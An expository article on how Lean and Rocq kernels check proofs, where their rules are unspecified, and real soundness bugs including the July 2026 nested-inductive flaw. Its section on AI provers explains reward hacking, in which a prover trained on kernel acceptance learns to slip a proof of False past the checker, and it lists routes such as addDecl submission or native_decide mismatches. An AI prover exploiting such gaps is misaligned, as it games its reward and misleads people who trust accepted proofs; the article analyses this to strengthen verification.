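# Specification gaps in dependent type theory and their exploitation by automated provers

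## How a proof assistant checks a proof

A proof assistant is a program that checks mathematics written in a formal language. The user states definitions and theorems and supplies a proof of each theorem, which the program accepts or rejects. Two of the best known are Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research, and Rocq, which was called Coq until 2025. Mathematicians use them to check long or intricate arguments, and engineers use them to prove that software does what it should. Both are based on dependent type theory, a single language whose rules cover data, programs, statements and proofs. A comparatively small part of the program, the kernel, checks every finished proof against those rules, so trust in the whole system depends mostly on trust in the kernel.

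Developers put some of the rules into kernels before anyone had fully written them down or proved them safe. For a long time this worried mostly specialists. A person who wants to know whether a theorem is true has little to gain from a faulty proof that the checker accepts. The risk is greater with AI systems that write proofs, because their developers often train them on little besides whether the kernel accepts their proofs.

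### Propositions as types

Type theory gets its name from the fact that every expression has a type, according to *Dependent Type Theory*, a chapter of Lean's textbook. The notation `t : A` means that t has type A, so `3 : Nat` means that 3 is a natural number. For types A and B, `A → B` is the type of functions that take an element of A and return an element of B. In a dependent function type, the type of the result may depend on the argument. Lean's *The Type System* gives the example of a function that returns a pair when its argument is `true` and a string when its argument is `false`.

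Logic uses the same notation. The statement 2 + 2 = 4 is a type, and its elements are its proofs. The Imperial College course notes *Types and terms* explain that 2 + 2 = 5 is also a proposition, and so a type, but has no elements. To prove a statement, one writes an expression, called a proof term, whose type is that statement.

Implication then needs no new machinery, since a proof of `p → q` is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. Lean's *Propositions and Proofs* begins with the statement `p → q → p` ("if p, then if q, then p"). Its proof is

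```lean
fun hp : p => fun hq : q => hp
```

which takes a proof of p and a proof of q and hands back the proof of p. Applying a function to an argument is the old rule of modus ponens: from "p implies q" and p, infer q. A proof of "for every n, P(n)" is a dependent function that takes a number n and returns a proof of P(n) for that particular n. Checking a proof has therefore become a matter of checking that an expression has the right type, and compilers do something similar to ordinary programs all day long.

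Types themselves have types. Carneiro (2024) notes in *Lean4Lean* that a type of all types, including itself, leads to Girard's paradox, which gives every type an element and therefore every proposition a proof. Lean avoids this with a hierarchy of universes, each numbered by its universe level. `Nat` belongs to `Type 0`, `Type 0` belongs to `Type 1`, and so on. Below them all is `Prop`, the universe of propositions, which has two properties that the other universes lack. A statement about every type in a universe is still a proposition, however large that universe is, and the kernel treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal.

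### Inductive types and recursors

Apart from functions and universes, nearly everything in Lean comes from inductive types. An inductive type is a list of constructors, the basic ways of building its elements, and it contains only what those constructors build. The textbook chapter Lean's *Inductive Types* starts with the days of the week, a type with seven constructors that take no arguments. The natural numbers need two:

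```lean
inductive Nat where
  | zero : Nat
  | succ : Nat → Nat
```

Zero is a number, and `succ n`, the successor of n, is a number whenever n is. The numeral 2 stands for `succ (succ zero)`.

Constructors only put numbers together. To use a number, one needs the recursor, a constant that Lean generates from the list of constructors. For the natural numbers it has this type, with `Sort u` standing for any universe, `Prop` included:

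```lean
Nat.rec : {motive : Nat → Sort u} →
  motive zero →
  ((n : Nat) → motive n → motive (succ n)) →
  (t : Nat) → motive t
```

The motive assigns to each number the type of result wanted for it. The user supplies a result for zero and a step that turns a result for n into a result for `succ n`, and the recursor returns a result for every number. The same constant provides definition by recursion when the motive gives types of data, and the principle of mathematical induction when it gives propositions.

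The recursor also computes. Leaving out the motive, and writing z for the zero case and s for the step, Carneiro states two rules:

```
rec z s zero      ≡  z
rec z s (succ n)  ≡  s n (rec z s n)
```

The sign ≡ means that the kernel may replace either side with the other whenever it likes.

All this makes an inductive declaration a weightier act than an ordinary definition. An ordinary definition abbreviates something that the language could already express. "New inductive types extend Lean's core logic," in the words of the reference manual's own chapter, Lean's *Inductive Types*: each one brings new constants and new computation rules, so the kernel has to turn away declarations that would wreck the logic. Suppose it admitted a type `Bad` with the single constructor

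```lean
bad : (Bad → False) → Bad
```

where `False` is the standard proposition with no proofs. Every element of `Bad` would have the form `bad g`, for some function g from `Bad` to `False`. Now define a function f from `Bad` to `False` by f (bad g) = g (bad g). Then `bad f` is an element of `Bad`, and `f (bad f)` is a proof of `False`.

Lean blocks this with a rule called strict positivity, which forbids the new type from appearing in the argument type of a function that a constructor takes. The rule is easy to apply by eye to a simple type like `Nat`, but much harder to state when several types refer to one another, or when the new type is a parameter of another type, as in a tree that holds a list of trees.

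### From source text to the kernel

Hardly anyone writes proof terms in full. Lean's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes the stages between what the user types and what the kernel receives. A parser turns the text into a syntax tree, which the elaborator translates into the core type theory. The elaborator infers types that the user left implicit, determines which addition a plus sign refers to, and runs tactics, which are commands such as `induction` that construct pieces of a proof. It also rewrites pattern matching and recursion as uses of recursors. The textbook's function from weekdays to the numbers 1 to 7 takes nine short lines of source, from which Lean builds auxiliary definitions several times as long, which ultimately use the weekday recursor. The Lean community's *Elaboration* calls the elaborator "quite a large piece of code". Rocq also separates elaboration from the kernel,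 and its *Language extensions* describes the conveniences that elaboration adds to the kernel's language and how the system translates them into that language.

The kernel does much less. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write a checker of their own, sets out what happens when a theorem arrives:

1. The kernel confirms that the theorem's name is new, that its statement really is a type, and that the statement contains no stray variables.
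2. It infers the type of the proof term, which amounts to finding out what the proof actually proves.
3. It tests whether that type is definitionally equal to the statement, meaning equal by computation. If so, the theorem enters the environment, the store of everything accepted so far.

The kernel checks an inductive type's constructors and recursor. An axiom has no proof, so the kernel checks only that its statement is well-typed. Anyone can therefore declare a false axiom, so careful users have Lean print the axioms a theorem depends on. They usually accept the standard library's three.

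This division of labour satisfies the de Bruijn criterion, so a reader can ignore bugs in even an elaborate proof search and rely on a small program that checks the result. A faulty tactic produces a faulty term, and the kernel rejects it. Recursors keep Lean's kernel smaller still, because it needs no separate check that recursive functions terminate.

The same openness exposes the kernel to declarations that have skipped some of Lean's checks. Much of Lean is written in Lean, and a user's file can contain metaprograms, which are code that runs while Lean processes the file. Tactics are metaprograms. A metaprogram can build a declaration as data, constructor by constructor, and submit it directly through `addDecl`, a Lean function that adds declarations to the environment. This route bypasses the command that users normally type to declare an inductive type, so it skips any check that only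 that command performs.

By default, Lean's `inductive` command rejects certain types whose universe could turn out to be either `Prop` or something larger, though an option turns this check off. The elaborator makes this check only to steer people away from declarations of little use. The kernel still has to check correctly every declaration that anyone could construct, including forms that the ordinary syntax would never produce.

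Some metaprograms bypass the kernel by using low-level functions to write an unchecked theorem into the environment, or by turning on a debugging option that skips the check. These tricks leave the kernel's rules unchanged, so they can be caught by running the stored declarations through a kernel again. Rechecking doesn't catch a term that the kernel itself wrongly accepts, because the term passes the second time as well.

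### Checking that 2 + 2 = 4

Equality is one more inductive type. It has a single constructor, `refl`, and `refl x` is a proof that x = x. That looks too feeble to prove anything interesting, yet it is enough here:

```lean
theorem two_add_two : 2 + 2 = 4 := Eq.refl 4
```

The kernel infers that `Eq.refl 4` has type 4 = 4, but the theorem to be proved is 2 + 2 = 4. These are different expressions, so the kernel accepts the proof only if they are definitionally equal, which depends on whether 2 + 2 computes to 4.

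Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number. Adding zero to m gives m, and adding `succ n` to m gives the successor of m + n. In terms of the recursor, m + k is `rec m s k`, where the step s ignores its first argument and puts `succ` in front of its second. The calculation runs:

```
2 + 2  ≡  rec 2 s (succ (succ zero))
       ≡  succ (rec 2 s (succ zero))
       ≡  succ (succ (rec 2 s zero))
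       ≡  succ (succ 2)
       ≡  succ (succ (succ (succ zero)))
```

The numeral 4 is shorthand for the last line, so the two types match and the kernel accepts the theorem. If the claim had been 2 + 2 = 5, the comparison would have ended with four successors on one side and five on the other, and the kernel would have rejected it.

Lean's kernel uses a fast library for arithmetic on large numbers, because counting in successors would be too slow. According to Lean's *Natural Numbers*, a mismatch between the built-in operations and the official definitions could undermine soundness.

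Definitional equality covers more than sums. The kernel may unfold a defined name, substitute an argument into a function, or apply a recursor to a constructor, as often as it needs to. None of these steps appears in the proof term. For example, `Eq.refl 4` does not record the addition, and the proof of a much larger sum would differ only in the number. This keeps proofs short, but it also means that a reader cannot inspect the kernel's computation by reading the proof term.

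### Equalities that need a proof

Computation has limits, and addition shows where they lie. For an unknown number n, the equation n + 0 = n holds by `refl`, because it is the first clause of the definition; the Lean community's *The Natural Numbers and Induction in Lean* notes that both defining equations of addition hold this way. Turn the sum around and `refl` fails. To compute 0 + n, the recursor has to see whether n is zero or a successor, and n is a variable, so the calculation stops before it starts. Any single instance, such as 0 + 7 = 7, is fine. The general statement is equally true, but it takes induction, as *Proving 1+1=2 and other advanced theorems* (2023) walks through. As a proof term it looks like this:

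```lean
theorem zero_add (n : Nat) : 0 + n = n :=
  Nat.rec (motive := fun k => 0 + k = k)
    rfl
    (fun k ih => congrArg Nat.succ ih)
    n
```

The motive is the statement to prove. In the zero case, 0 + 0 computes to 0, so `rfl`, a short form of `refl`, proves 0 + 0 = 0. In the successor case, `ih` is the induction hypothesis, a proof that 0 + k = k. Applying succ to both sides with `congrArg` gives a proof that succ (0 + k) = succ k. The recursor requires a proof that 0 + succ k = succ k. The kernel accepts the first proof as a proof of the second statement because 0 + succ k computes to succ (0 + k), which makes the two statements definitionally equal.

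An equality like this, which has a proof but does not hold by computation, is a propositional equality. The difference matters when types depend on numbers. Lean defines a type `LengthList α n` of lists with exactly n entries from a type α. The kernel treats `LengthList Int (2 + 2)` and `LengthList Int 4` as the same type, so a list of either type can be used where the other is expected. It treats `LengthList Int (0 + n)` and `LengthList Int n` as different types, even after someone has proved `zero_add`, and the user has to convert between them by explicitly applying that theorem.

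Safety is another reason to limit definitional equality. The kernel checks a proof term for a propositional equality but decides a definitional equality without one, so each rule that lets it treat more expressions as equal makes proofs easier to write but is also another rule it must implement correctly.

### Why one proof of False is enough

`False` is an inductive type with no constructors at all. Its recursor still exists, and it follows the usual pattern of one case per constructor, which here means no cases. Give it a proof of `False` and any statement whatever, and it returns a proof of that statement. The textbook, Lean's own, shows how little this takes. It declares an axiom named `unsound` that asserts `False`, and derives 1 = 0 in one line:

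```lean
theorem ex : 1 = 0 := False.elim unsound
```

The same line proves any open conjecture, or its negation.

The initial mistake does not have to involve `False` directly. If a faulty kernel treated 4 and 5 as definitionally equal, for example, `Eq.refl 4` would count as a proof of 4 = 5. Recursion on the natural numbers can define a function F that returns the proposition `True` at 4 and `False` everywhere else. F(4) is `True`, which has a proof, and substituting 5 for 4 turns that proof into a proof of F(5), which is `False`. More generally, Lean defines "not p" as `p → False`, so if the kernel ever accepts a proof of a statement whose negation also has a proof, applying the proof of the negation to the proof of the statement gives `False`. A rare bug in an obscure feature of a proof checker can therefore be enough to prove everything, whereas a similar bug in ordinary software tends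 to affect only what uses that feature.

### Consistency of the theory, soundness of the kernel

A kernel could accept a proof of `False` because the rules of the type theory allow one, in which case even a kernel with no bugs would accept it. The rules might also be consistent but implemented incorrectly in the kernel.

A theory is consistent if `False` cannot be proved from its rules and accepted axioms alone. Carneiro argues that Lean's theory is consistent by translating it into set theory. Each type becomes a set, and each term becomes an element of the set for its type. Each proposition becomes either the empty set or a set with one element. `False` becomes the empty set, so it has no proof, because a proof would be an element of that set.

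The argument translates the universes into very large sets, so it needs a strong assumption. It shows that Lean is consistent if ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, remains consistent with infinitely many inaccessible cardinals added. These are infinite sizes so large that ZFC cannot prove they exist. Some such assumption is unavoidable because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory of this strength cannot prove its own consistency. Carneiro has also reported a gap in the proof of a supporting theorem, but still expects the theorem to hold and has pointed to another way to prove the main result.

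A kernel is sound if it accepts only what the rules allow. Soundness is thus a property of a program, and Lean's official kernel is written in C++. *Type Checking in Lean 4* gives outsiders a practical test. If only the three standard axioms are allowed, no input file should get a proof of `False` past the checker "under any circumstances". One can also try to prove soundness as a theorem, which requires a precise statement of the rules and a kernel in a language that people can reason about. Carneiro's *Lean4Lean* presents a second Lean kernel, written in Lean itself partly for that purpose.

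Researchers use "soundness" loosely, applying it also to Carneiro's theorem about sets and often to consistency. The distinction still matters because the repairs differ. A programmer can fix a kernel that breaks a clear rule, but if the rule itself is missing or wrong, somebody has to do the mathematics first.

Rejecting a valid proof delays the user but does far less harm than accepting an invalid one, which may make every theorem the kernel has checked meaningless. Lean's kernel accepts fewer equalities than its theory contains, because no algorithm can decide them all. It can accept that a equals b and that b equals c, yet reject that a equals c. Carneiro calls such failures extremely rare, and a user can get around one by supplying the middle step.

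### AI provers and the kernel's verdict

An AI prover is a system, now usually built on a language model, that writes proofs for a proof assistant. Developers commonly train these systems with reinforcement learning. The model receives a formal statement and writes many attempted proofs, the proof assistant checks each one, and training makes attempts like the accepted ones more likely. Developers often evaluate the finished system by the share of a set of problems for which it produces an accepted proof. This approach is appealing because checking takes little compute, nobody has to read the proofs, and a fluent but wrong argument gets no credit.

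The developers want proved theorems, but they reward any proof the checker accepts, even if the checker should have rejected it. Reward hacking means earning a reward in a way its designers did not intend, which here means getting a proof accepted that proves nothing. The prover need not intend to deceive. If one attempt in a million happens to get a proof of `False` past the kernel, it earns the same reward as a valid proof, and training makes that attempt more likely next time. The exploit also generalises unusually well, since the checker would then accept the same few lines as a proof for every other problem in the set.

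Lean's guidance on validating proofs separates honest proof attempts, which may contain mistakes, from malicious ones, which exploit bugs or mislead the user. It treats unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious and recommends its strictest procedure for them: build the proof in a sandbox, export it, replay it through the kernel outside the sandbox, and compare the theorem with a trusted copy of the statement. This guards against metaprograms that tamper with the environment and theorems that differ from the one requested. The guidance notes that the procedure still assumes, among other things, that Lean's logic is sound and that the kernel implements it correctly.

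## What counts as a specification gap

A specification gap is a point where no complete written rule determines what a kernel should accept, or where a rule exists but nobody has proved it safe. A rule is safe if the theory still has no proof of `False` once it includes the rule. At a gap, there is no reliable standard for judging whether the kernel is wrong. Much of Lean does have such a standard. For example, the rule for applying a function to an argument appears in any textbook on type theory, so we can check whether a kernel follows it.

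Specification gaps belong to the theory, whereas a soundness bug is a flaw in a particular checker. A gap may be harmless, since the kernel may still behave soundly there, and someone may later prove that it does. A kernel can also accept a proof of `False` where the rule is completely clear.

### Failures that are not gaps

An implementation bug is a place where the kernel departs from a rule that somebody wrote down or plainly intended. Carneiro found an example while trying to prove his Lean4Lean kernel correct. Lean stores a packed summary with each expression so that the kernel can skip needless work. Among other things, the summary records whether the expression contains variables. A deeply nested expression could overflow the summary. The code detected the overflow and printed an error, but then continued with the value 0, which marked the expression as having no variables. Carneiro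 took a universe level u and repeatedly took the maximum of 0 and the level, about 17 million times, which doesn't change its value. Lean then treated the result as free of variables, which let him derive that universe 0 equals universe 1. Recognizing the mistake required no new theory, since an expression either contains a variable or doesn't. Lean's developers fixed the bug after his report.

Other faults lie beneath the kernel, in the compiler and runtime that execute Lean programs. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, a post by the security company Trail of Bits, exploits one of these. Lean's low-level function for slicing strings has both a logical definition, which theorems are about, and a fast native implementation. For a one-byte slice at an extremely large position, the logical definition returns the empty string, but the native code returned the whole original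 string. The tactic `native_decide` proves statements by running compiled code and accepting the result. The post used ordinary evaluation to prove that the slice was empty and `native_decide` to prove that the same slice was "a truly marvelous proof", then derived Fermat's Last Theorem from the contradiction.

Trail of Bits, which found the mismatch while using GPT-5.6 for code review, stresses that it is not a kernel soundness issue. The compiled answer enters the proof as an extra axiom, which Lean lists when a user asks what the theorem depends on. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Lean's developers merged a fix for the memory-safety problem about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. *Type Checking in Lean 4* lists native replacements for Lean functions among the trust assumptions for compiled programs, separately from those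 for proofs. Carneiro calls letting compiled code settle a proof "unsound by design" because a user can attach C code unrelated to the logical definition, and he leaves the feature out of Lean4Lean.

A misstated theorem involves no faulty software at all. The kernel checks a correct proof of a statement that doesn't say what its author claims. Karazoupis (2026), in *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, built one on purpose from Goldbach's conjecture, here in the form that every even number n from 6 upwards is the sum of two odd primes p and q. The change amounts to this:

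```
claimed:     p + q = n
submitted:   (p + q) - n = 0
```

The two statements look equivalent, but subtraction on Lean's natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0. The primes 3 and 3 therefore satisfy the submitted statement for every n. Comparator Live, a public service that checks Lean proofs, reported that all six of its kernel checks accepted the proof. When Karazoupis tested the pair with exact arithmetic, it added up to the target in only one of 999,998 cases, when the target was 6. As he says, this is no evidence against the kernels, because the submitted statement is true.

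A Lean expert would probably spot the old trap of truncated subtraction in a one-line statement, but errors in long statements are harder to find. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post for mathematicians, discusses the formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, where a reader has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions to be sure the theorem means what it should. Other mismatches only mislead readers who assume the code proves more than was claimed. Of 290 OpenAI theorems that came with Lean code, Xena counts around 38 where the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did. *Type Checking in Lean 4* mentions two deliberate tricks that a minimal checker doesn't protect against: altering a definition so deep in the dependencies that no referee will look, and hiding the change behind lookalike Unicode characters.

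The formal theorem can also be right while the written proof remains unchecked. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) compares OpenAI's paper on the Navier–Stokes equations with the accompanying Lean code. One lemma in the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input. The closest Lean theorem needs m + 5, which makes it weaker, and its proof sums a different series. Bastounis and colleagues accept that the Lean code shows the theorem to be correct and don't claim that the written proof is wrong, but they argue that the code doesn't verify the written proof. In a smaller test, they gave a chatbot a proof with the wrong factorisation of a cubic and asked for a Lean version. The chatbot returned a proof with the right factors, which Lean accepted even though the argument they had supplied was wrong.

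People checking the kernel's treatment of nested inductive types now have to assemble a reference from several places. A complete theory of those types would have given them one, though it would not have fixed the overflow, the string function or the Goldbach statement.

### Where the rules are written down

Carneiro's 2019 master's thesis, *The Type Theory of Lean*, is the nearest thing Lean has to an official theory. It gives the typing rules, the rules for definitional equality, and the full algorithm for generating the recursor of a single inductive type. It also argues that Lean is consistent by translating it into set theory with inaccessible cardinals. In a 2021 online exchange with Huỳnh, Carneiro called the result equiconsistency because the consistency of Lean also implies the consistency of that set theory.

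The thesis, however, describes Lean 3, whose kernel had no mutual or nested types. The elaborator translated them into single inductive types before passing them to the kernel. *A Novice-Friendly Induction Tactic for Lean* (2020) says it did this "imperfectly", and its author wondered whether the kernel should have supported such types after all. Lean 4's kernel does support them, and Carneiro explains that the old translation was inefficient and couldn't handle every declaration. But the kernel still checked the terms that the old translation produced, even if the elaborator had made a mistake. The translation of nested types is now part of the kernel, so users have to trust it.

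Lean 4's kernel also gained built-in arithmetic, primitive projections and eta for structures. A primitive projection directly extracts a field from a structure, such as the first half of a pair. Eta makes any structure definitionally equal to the one rebuilt from its own fields. Carneiro regards most of the additions as abbreviations for things the theory already had. However, nested types and eta change the theory enough that the thesis's soundness proof no longer applies directly. He credits Sebastian Ullrich's 2023 dissertation with covering some of the changes.

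Chris Bailey's *Type Checking in Lean 4* is the most detailed guide for Lean 4 itself and gives pseudocode for much of the kernel. Its coverage compares with the thesis's as follows.

| Kernel feature | 2019 thesis (Lean 3) | *Type Checking in Lean 4* |
|---|---|---|
| Single inductive types | Full algorithm and consistency proof | List of checks; one worked recursor, no general rule for building them |
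| Mutual types | Not covered | A few sentences |
| Nested types | Not covered | Three steps in prose and one example |
| Eta for structures | A mild form, for pairs | Pseudocode |
| Primitive projections | Not covered | Pseudocode |
| Built-in numbers | Not covered | Rules for nine operations |

Even the well-covered rows are incomplete. Carneiro counts 15 built-in functions on the natural numbers, including a bitwise "and" that Bailey's list omits. The book's "Recursors" section only points to another section. Its example of a nested type mistakenly changes a constructor's argument from an array in the original declaration to a list in the translated one. A careful programmer will see what Bailey meant, but someone settling a dispute about the kernel needs more than that. Under *Further reading*, he lists the thesis, Lean4Lean, Peter Dybjer's 1994 paper on inductive families and the official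 kernel's source code.

Lean's reference manual explains universes, functions and inductive types in prose, with examples, for users. The source code covers everything, since it determines what Lean accepts. Joachim Breitner, who later reviewed the repair of the July 2026 bug, describes in *nested inductives in the kernel* (2024) how he tried to find out what the kernel does with a tree that holds a list of trees. He had thought that the elaborator still removed nested types, but the recursor that Lean printed suggested otherwise. He then turned to the thesis, found that it excludes even mutual types, and worked out the answer from a comment in the C++ code.

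A kernel's source code makes a poor specification for that kernel, because the kernel conforms to it by definition. Test suites help a little, because they settle particular cases independently of any one kernel, but they leave all other cases open. For example, Lean Kernel Arena's *sonanoda*, a results page for one experimental checker, shows 102 inputs that a checker should accept and 49 that it should reject.

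Rocq is better specified. Its reference manual gives formal typing rules for the core language, including inductive types, and the MetaRocq project has formalized much of the theory in Rocq itself. The guard checker, which tests that recursive functions terminate, is still an assumption in MetaRocq. According to Carneiro, MetaRocq also lacks two features that Rocq's standard library needs. For those parts, too, people rely on the manual and the source code.

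### Degrees of gap

The worst specification gap is a rule that nobody has written down. Each inductive type brings its own computation rules, so Carneiro's formal version of Lean's theory lets a declaration add new definitional equalities. Without a restriction, a declaration could make 4 definitionally equal to 5. Carneiro writes that the restriction on inductive declarations is "not yet pinned down", and he calls this a known gap and the largest piece of theoretical work left. Until someone states the restriction, nobody can prove it safe.

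Nested types show how a program's behavior can stand in for a missing specification. The recursor for a tree of lists takes one motive for trees and another for lists of trees. More containers require more motives, and Carneiro notes that their order reveals the order in which the kernel visited the parts of the declaration. Proofs that use the recursor have to supply the motives in that order, so an independent checker has to reproduce the official kernel's arbitrary traversal order. He would prefer a specification that allowed several strategies, with a proof that they are all sound.

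Eta for structures has a written rule, and a short one. If s is a structure with n fields and `mk` is its constructor, then

```
s  ≡  mk s.1 ... s.n
```

Nobody has proved that the rule is safe for Lean as it now stands. Carneiro believes that it poses no soundness issue and that his main results should survive it. There are decent reasons to think so, since the equation already had a proof in Lean before it became definitional, and the thesis included a mild form of the rule for pairs.

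Carneiro's thesis contains a faulty paper proof of a supporting theorem, unique typing, which says that any two types of the same term are definitionally equal. Typing and equality depend on each other in Lean, and Carneiro handled this circularity by sorting derivations into numbered levels. His argument required that substituting a term from level j into a derivation from level i give a result no higher than the larger of i and j, but the result can be as high as i + j. Carneiro has therefore downgraded the theorem to a conjecture. The consistency result can be proved without it, but proving a kernel correct requires some form of unique typing.

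Pen-and-paper proofs about Rocq can also leave their assumptions unclear, whereas a machine-checked proof would have to list them. *Does proof of coq consistency need axiom of choice?*, a thread on the Rocq forum, discusses a 2011 consistency proof by Lee and Werner that works in set theory without the axiom of choice. One reply cites a later dissertation in which Timany writes that it is unclear how they avoid the axiom.

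Lastly, a rule can be written down and well understood while the kernel only approximates it, as Lean's kernel does with definitional equality. When somebody suggested that Lean's definitional equality was undecidable, Carneiro (2022) answered that this depends on the meaning of the term, since his thesis distinguishes the relation in the theory from the one the algorithm computes. The algorithm misses some equalities that hold, but a prover can't exploit that.

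Approximation in the other direction is more dangerous. Lean's official kernel applies its fast arithmetic to any definition named `Nat.add` without checking that the definition describes addition, a check that Lean4Lean does perform. Carneiro calls the official kernel's behavior "technically unsound", though exploiting it would require replacing Lean's basic library, which Lean doesn't support.

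### The July 2026 bug as a test case

In July 2026 an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture got past Lean's kernel, which had failed to type-check certain arguments inside a nested inductive type. A few days later, Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura (2026), wrote in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* that the flaw was "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory". But Carneiro had already reported in 2024 that "not much work has been done on the theoretical side" to define what an inductive declaration, including a nested one, should generate. This raises the question of how the kernel could break a rule that nobody has defined.

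De Moura's statement implies that the kernel broke a rule, and it did. Every term in a declaration must be well typed, and no version of Lean's theory would accept an ill-typed argument, however it treats nested types. Lean's front end and nanoda, the independent kernel that Bailey wrote in Rust, both check these arguments, which supports his position. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), the release note for the repair, likewise describes handling that "was incomplete and bypassed the type checker". The developers had a first fix ready an hour after the report, and it required no new mathematics.

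Carneiro claims only that there is not yet a complete account of what these declarations should produce, which was true before the bug and remained true after the fix. His statement doesn't imply that the theory of nested types is inconsistent, or that a missing rule caused this bug, which hadn't come to light when he first wrote the statement.

Both statements can be true, because the kernel broke a general typing rule in an area where the specific rules are missing. De Moura's phrase would be wrong only if it meant that the metatheory of nested types has no gaps, and he rules out that reading in his postmortem. He writes there that Lean4Lean's consistency proof does not yet cover inductive types, and that finishing this part of the verification would have exposed the bug.

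The gap probably helped the bug persist, though it didn't cause it. Carneiro had ported Lean4Lean's treatment of inductive types from the official kernel, which lacked the same check. If the rule had been written down, he or anyone else writing a checker could have compared the code with it.

The first fix made the kernel type-check the arguments it had been skipping. The follow-up repair is harder to classify. De Moura reports that it came after Arthur Adjedj raised a related case. The kernel now also checks that whatever fills a parameter position in a nested type is really used as a parameter, meaning roughly that it stays fixed throughout the declaration. That requirement goes beyond ordinary typing, and *Type Checking in Lean 4* doesn't mention it in its three steps for nested types. The check can be described as an intended rule that the code had neglected, but it looks at least as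 much like the developers deciding part of the rule under pressure from an exploit.

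## Inductive types that refer to each other or sit inside other types

The main test a kernel applies to a single inductive type is strict positivity, which is short and well understood. Types that refer to one another need an extended test, and types that occur inside another type's parameter need a further extension. This further extension is the least well specified part of Lean's kernel, and it failed in July 2026.

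### Strict positivity

The type `Bad` in the earlier example stored functions from itself to `False`. Any type that stores functions out of itself causes similar trouble, even if those functions return something harmless. Suppose a kernel admitted a type `D` with the constructor

```lean
mk : (D → Nat) → D
```

Every element of `D` then has the form `mk g`, for some function g from `D` to the natural numbers. Define a function f by f (mk g) = g (mk g) + 1. Applying f to the element `mk f` gives

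```
f (mk f)  ≡  f (mk f) + 1
```

Some number now equals its own successor, so `False` follows. The contradiction arises because g can be applied to the element that contains g.

Lamiaux, Forster and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Inductive Types*, a preprint on the French archive HAL, define strict positivity precisely enough to apply it mechanically. Take each argument of each constructor and look at its type T. The new type I may be absent from T altogether. If it occurs, one of these must hold:

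- T is I itself, applied to terms that don't mention I.
- T is a function type A → B, where A doesn't mention I and B satisfies the same rule.

A constructor of `D` may therefore take a function from `Nat` to `D`, but not a function from `D` to `Nat`. The former produces a tree with infinitely many branches at each node.

A looser rule would count arrows and allow I to the left of an even number of them, as in (I → Prop) → Prop. According to Lamiaux and colleagues, Coquand and Paulin showed in 1988 that this rule leads to a contradiction. Suppose a constructor `mk` takes an argument of that type. Each predicate P on I then has a code, the element `mk (fun Q => Q = P)`, and different predicates have different codes. Let R be the predicate that holds of x when x is the code of some predicate that is false of x, and let r be the code of R. If R holds of r, r is the code of a predicate that is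 false of r. That predicate can only be R, so R is false of r. If R is false of r, r is the code of a predicate that is false of r, so R holds of r.

The argument relies on `Prop`, because R is a statement about all predicates on I, including R itself. It is still an open question whether the looser rule is safe in a theory without such a universe.

### Types defined together

Mutual inductive types are several types in one declaration, each of which may mention the others. The standard example defines even and odd numbers in terms of each other:

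```lean
mutual
inductive Even : Nat → Prop
  | zero : Even 0
  | succ : (n : Nat) → Odd n → Even (n + 1)
inductive Odd : Nat → Prop
  | succ : (n : Nat) → Even n → Odd (n + 1)
end
```

Zero is even, the successor of an odd number is even, and the successor of an even number is odd. The recursor needs one motive for each type. With some bookkeeping left out, it looks like this for `Even`:

```lean
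Even.rec : {P Q : Nat → Prop} →
  P 0 →
  ((n : Nat) → Odd n → Q n → P (n + 1)) →
  ((n : Nat) → Even n → P n → Q (n + 1)) →
  (n : Nat) → Even n → P n
```

`Odd.rec` takes the same motives and three cases, but ends with `Odd n → Q n`. To prove that every even number is twice some number, let P n state that n = 2k for some k, and let Q n state that n = 2k + 1 for some k. Zero is 2 × 0. If n = 2k + 1, then n + 1 = 2(k + 1). If n = 2k, then n + 1 = 2k + 1. The recursor combines these facts into a proof for every even number. A recursor with only P would not be enough, because each step to an even number starts from an odd one.

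Strict positivity applies to the whole block, so no constructor of either type may take a function whose argument type mentions either of them. Lamiaux and colleagues think Rocq and Lean enforce the same condition for these types, but they couldn't be certain because Lean's manual doesn't state the condition explicitly.

Mutual types are a convenience, since a single type with an extra label can do the same work:

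```lean
inductive Parity : Bool → Nat → Prop where
  | zero : Parity true 0
  | evenSucc : (n : Nat) → Parity false n → Parity true (n + 1)
  | oddSucc  : (n : Nat) → Parity true n → Parity false (n + 1)
```

`Parity true n` now means that n is even, and `Parity false n` means that n is odd. The label is an index, which is an argument of the type that can differ between constructors. A parameter stays fixed throughout a declaration, like the element type of a list.

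### A tree that holds a list of trees

A nested type puts the new type inside the parameter of an existing one, which serves as its container:

```lean
inductive Tree where
  | node : List Tree → Tree
```

Each node holds a list of subtrees, and a leaf is a node with an empty list. Strict positivity as stated above does not cover this case, because `List Tree` is neither `Tree` nor a function type. Whether such a definition is safe depends on how the container uses its parameter. `List` only stores elements, so `Tree` is safe. A type `Fn α` whose one constructor takes a function from α to `Nat` is also harmless by itself, but a type `T` whose constructor takes an `Fn T` is essentially the contradictory `D`.

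Lean's kernel settles the question by reducing the nested type to a mutual one. Breitner reconstructed the procedure from the source code. First, the kernel makes a private copy of the container, specialised to trees, and puts it in the same block:

```lean
mutual
inductive Tree where
  | node : TreeList → Tree
inductive TreeList where
  | nil : TreeList
  | cons (first : Tree) (rest : TreeList) : TreeList
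end
```

It then checks this block by the rules for mutual types and generates the recursors. With `Fn` as the container, the copy would have a constructor that takes a function from the new type to `Nat`, and the kernel would reject the block. Finally, the kernel translates back, replacing `TreeList` with `List Tree` throughout the constructors and recursors. The copy then disappears, so users never meet it. The recursor that remains, with its two motives named P and Q, is this one:

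```lean
Tree.rec : {P : Tree → Sort u} → {Q : List Tree → Sort u} →
  ((ts : List Tree) → Q ts → P (Tree.node ts)) →
  Q [] →
  ((t : Tree) → (ts : List Tree) → P t → Q ts → Q (t :: ts)) →
  (t : Tree) → P t
```

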